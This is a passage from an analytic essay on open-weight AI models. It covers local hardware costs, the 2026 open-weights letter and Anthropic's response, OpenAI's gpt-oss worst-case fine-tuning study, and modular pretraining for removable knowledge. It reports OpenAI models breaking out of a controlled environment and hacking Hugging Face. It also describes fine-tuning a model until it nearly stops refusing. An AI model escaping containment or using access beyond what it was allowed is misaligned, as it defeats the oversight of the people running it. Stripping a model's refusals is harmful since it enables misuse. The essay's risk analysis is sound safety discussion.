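| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | – | Several such servers |

The weight counts for V4 come from DeepSeek, and its count for Pro is slightly lower than Summyt's. The files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts because DeepSeek stores some weights at 8 bits. Running a model also takes memory for the text it is processing.

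V4 Flash uses only 13 billion of its weights for each token, which makes it fast, but it uses different ones from token to token, so the computer needs quick access to all of them. At 3 bits per weight, they take up about 107 gigabytes, and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a 3-bit version runs on a machine with 110 gigabytes of memory. A top-end laptop with 128 gigabytes could run it.

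The 4-bit version needs a bigger machine. In March 2025, as Willison reported, a developer ran an earlier DeepSeek model on a $9,499 Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory. It produced a little over 20 tokens a second. Running nonstop at that speed, it would generate about 630 million tokens a year, which DeepSeek sells for about $177 at Flash's price. Flash uses about a third as many weights per token as the earlier model, so it might run three times as fast and generate about $530 worth of tokens a year. Someone who borrowed the $9,499 at 20% interest would pay about $1,900 in interest in the first year, before electricity.

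Going into debt for such a machine therefore makes no sense as a way to save money. It could make sense for someone who needs privacy or cannot risk losing access, but most people can protect their access more cheaply by downloading the weights and renting a computer only if they need to run them. A one-terabyte drive is big enough for V4 Pro. Running it would take something like a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. Renting one still requires a hosting company, but a government that wanted to block access would have to stop every host, including those abroad.

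Berman's advice has held up better on quality than on cost. When he posted it, Flash scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's index and Pro scored 44. The July update raised Flash's score to 50 without making the main model any larger, so someone with a big enough home computer could now run a model that scored higher than April's Pro, which had needed a data centre.

Users still depend on DeepSeek for later versions. When it updated Pro in August, it first offered the new version only through its paid interface, and Willison could not confirm whether it would release the weights. DeepSeek then published them in an 893-gigabyte file.

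## The open-weights letter and gpt-oss: concentrated power against misuse

Most of the American AI industry publicly opposed restricting open models in July 2026. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July, and talk of sanctions and bans soon followed. On 24 July about 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter urging Washington not to limit open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive used his first post on X to share the letter. Berman covered the dispute in a video at least 47 minutes long, more than twice as long as his usual videos.

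### What the letter asked for

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Much of the signatories' case was about cost, competition and customers' control over their own data, and Berman had made similar points for years.

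They also argued that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They conceded that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they believed that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never notice.

Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day. Signing required little of a closed lab, because the letter does not commit signatories to publishing a model. Shepard (2026) pointed out that Nvidia and other chip sellers stood to gain.

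At least six of the signatories, including Nvidia and Together AI, have sponsored Berman's videos or worked with his company, Forward Future. Forward Future is not on the list of signatories, and its newsletter reported the letter on 27 July without taking a side.

### Anthropic's position and Berman's account of it

Berman took a side in the video. According to Martin, he called this the most important conversation in technology at the moment. He noted Anthropic's safety concerns but was disappointed that it opposed the open-source movement.

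Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on 27 July, writing that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". In Martin's summary, Berman uses the same phrase for open-source AI but doesn't limit it to models without dangerous capabilities.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to that danger, since the worst such model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones for this kind of misuse, because their developers lose control of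 them. But banning American businesses from using open models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He spoke well of proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities.

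It is unclear whether Berman made his video before or after this statement. Martin's summary was online by 4 August, but it gives no date for the video and mentions neither the letter nor the statement. The order affects how fair Berman was. On the afternoon of 27 July, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, still described Anthropic as the only major lab that had not signed. Axios called the company the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier. Someone who had seen only these accounts could reasonably speak of Anthropic's opposition.

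After the statement, "opposition to the open-source movement" is too broad a description, because Amodei rejected a ban and agreed with much of the letter. The word "opposition" may be Martin's rather than Berman's. Berman does seem to have described Anthropic's safety reasons correctly.

Amodei's position was still open to objection because he did not say what should happen to an open model that fails the safety test. The owner of a closed model that failed could add filters on its servers and try again, but the developer of an open model could not, because such filters do not come with the weights. The same test would therefore probably stop more open releases than closed ones. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, went further and argued that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

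Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, calls the statement ambiguous for a related reason. Amodei's praise covers only models without dangerous abilities, and the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic probably accepts weaker open models and wants a test that could block the strongest. Berman can fairly be disappointed by that, but the disagreement is narrower than the one in Martin's summary.

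### More eyes

Nobody can read weights like code, so for models the "eyeballs" argument in Berman's video has to be about testing. Open weights help with that because anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain an open model to see how dangerous it could become, whereas the owner of a closed model decides who may try.

Fixing a flaw is harder, because nobody has to install the corrected version. Users of open-source software usually install fixes because a bug puts them at risk, but a weak safeguard in a language model mostly endangers other people. So outside testing can make the next release safer, but it helps much less with the current one.

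Attackers can run the same tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models without interference from the owners' monitoring.

The signatories' claim that open models help defenders is stronger for software than for biology, because giving both sides the same model does not make them equal when defenders need much longer to use it. The programmer antirez, replying to Amodei on his blog, wrote that open-source maintainers outside the labs' special cyber programmes cannot find all the bugs they otherwise could, while attackers can get strong models or train open ones further. A maintainer who finds a bug first can often fix it within days. But Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even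 in the best case.

### Spreading power

Berman's other main argument is that open models keep a few corporations from monopolising AI. Amodei partly agrees about the danger. In an August post on X, covered by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, he said AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing it requires. He thought open models only partly solve this, since they also need computing power to train and run.

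This is a good reply to the strongest version of Berman's claim. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets a very capable model, but not the data centre to run it or the means to build its successor. Alexander similarly argues that open weights let people use a model but do not turn each of them into a frontier lab.

Open weights do weaken a lab's power over its customers, who can choose between hosts. More than a dozen signatories of the letter host open models or rent out the computing power to run them. These hosts and their chip suppliers, above all Nvidia, gain some of the power that a closed lab would have had. This spreads power less widely than Berman hopes, but it is still an improvement for customers who would otherwise depend on a single company.

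It can matter to governments too. Kahn reports that, partly because of the Fable 5 order, Britain was assessing what it would lose if cut off from American frontier models. An open model a few months behind the frontier would be a useful fallback if Britain had the chips to run it.

People also disagree about whether safety rules would themselves concentrate power. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic would use fear of AI to get rules that only it could easily meet. He says a testing agency would leave models waiting in long queues for approval. Amodei answers that many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. Such exemptions would protect most startups, but not a new lab that wanted to publish a model near the frontier, the kind of release that puts the most pressure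 on the closed labs.

### Are closed models any safer?

The letter's signatories say that relying on closed models is not inherently safe, and an incident the same month supported their claim. During research at OpenAI, several of the company's models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, the main site for open weights. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. In August, OpenAI still had some of its largest training runs on hold while it added controls.

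Antirez concludes from the incident that the first serious AI disaster will probably happen inside a frontier lab. He also considers leaks of closed models more dangerous than open releases. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, he says, so one employee with access and bad intentions could leak it, while open models come out after testing and after similarly capable closed models have been on sale for some time.

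He is right that keeping weights closed does not remove the risk, but his argument mainly supports better security inside the labs. A developer that plans to publish its weights still trains and tests the model privately first, so it can have the same accidents before release and then faces the risks of publication as well. Publication makes the weights available to everyone, whereas a leak might never happen, and a thief might keep the weights to himself.

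Closed labs also have more ways to respond when something goes wrong, such as the new filter Anthropic added for Fable 5. These measures help with the more ordinary problem of customers who get around the safeguards, but not with stolen weights or a model that escapes during testing.

### The gpt-oss test

Berman had reported evidence on misuse a year earlier, in his video on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. According to the summary *Matthew Berman*, he told viewers that OpenAI had filtered harmful material out of the training data and trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. OpenAI had also fine-tuned the models on biology and cybersecurity to try to make them dangerous, but they had not reached the "High" level of its safety framework. Outsiders could compete for a share of $500,000 by finding new safety problems.

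The fine-tuning experiment was the most informative of these measures. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had usually checked how often the released version of an open model refused harmful requests. Those checks give little information about what an attacker could turn the model into. The researchers therefore played the attacker themselves, assuming technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

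They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in the two dangerous fields and compared it with other models.

Overall, the result was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it was about level with o3. It was somewhat better at biology than the open models already available, though on most tests at least one of those came close to the version OpenAI released.

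Berman reported the result accurately, and it was a reasonable argument for releasing gpt-oss, though it was OpenAI's own assessment of a model it wanted to publish. The first step of the experiment also supports Anthropic's side of the later dispute, because it confirms that a determined user can overcome trained refusals. The model stayed below the threshold because its ability was limited.

That is why the result does not carry over to stronger models, which would start the same fine-tuning from a higher level. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its closed models, as High in biology when it published the study. Kahn reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had found that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks, the level above High. Since open models have trailed closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, open-weight models with similar skills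 could appear in 2027.

Comparing a new model only with existing open ones can also mislead over time. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, even as the series passes the threshold. OpenAI avoided this problem by also using a fixed threshold. A worst-case estimate made in 2025 may still become too low, because attackers can apply later training methods to the same weights.

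Alexander nevertheless sees no need to restrict open models yet. He expects AI to make attacks worse gradually, so that a small disaster would push governments to act before a much larger one. He admits that bioterrorist attacks are so rare that AI could improve a great deal between two of them. Another problem for his argument is that open weights can't be recalled once released. A ban after the first attack could stop future releases, but the attackers would still have the model that had just worked.

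### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

The dispute would be easier to settle if developers could publish a model that attackers cannot make dangerous. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that even the best methods for adding protection at the end of training have consistently failed after a little hostile fine-tuning.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start seems more promising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a model that was trained without text on biological hazards and was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models with protection added afterwards. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology skills. The remaining text was probably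 still enough to learn from.

Filtering has the drawback that nobody gets the missing knowledge, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get around this with removable parts. This is the research by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei mentioned as a possible way to make open models safer. They added small modules to the layers of a model, one for each sensitive subject. The output of such a layer is

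$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_{\text{core}}$ is the main part of the layer, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 otherwise. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part learns from it only some of the time. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. A developer could keep the full model for approved laboratories and delete the module from the published weights.

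In a small trial on children's stories, the researchers removed a model's module for stories about deadlines. The model then predicted those stories about as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen such stories matched an ordinary model 65% of the way through, because other stories contain much of the same language. The researchers then trained larger models on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a subject's module made a model about as hard to retrain on that subject as one trained on filtered data, and harder to retrain than one whose developers had tried to erase the knowledge after training.

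But the attack in this experiment was mild. The researchers retrained each model on only about half a million tokens, and expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the lost ability. OpenAI imagined an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend. The models were also small, with at most 5 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 560 times as many.

The method looks better suited to biology than to hacking. A general-purpose model without detailed knowledge of virology would still be useful to most people. But breaking into software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and a developer who removed those skills from a model would lose many of the customers Berman wants open models to serve.
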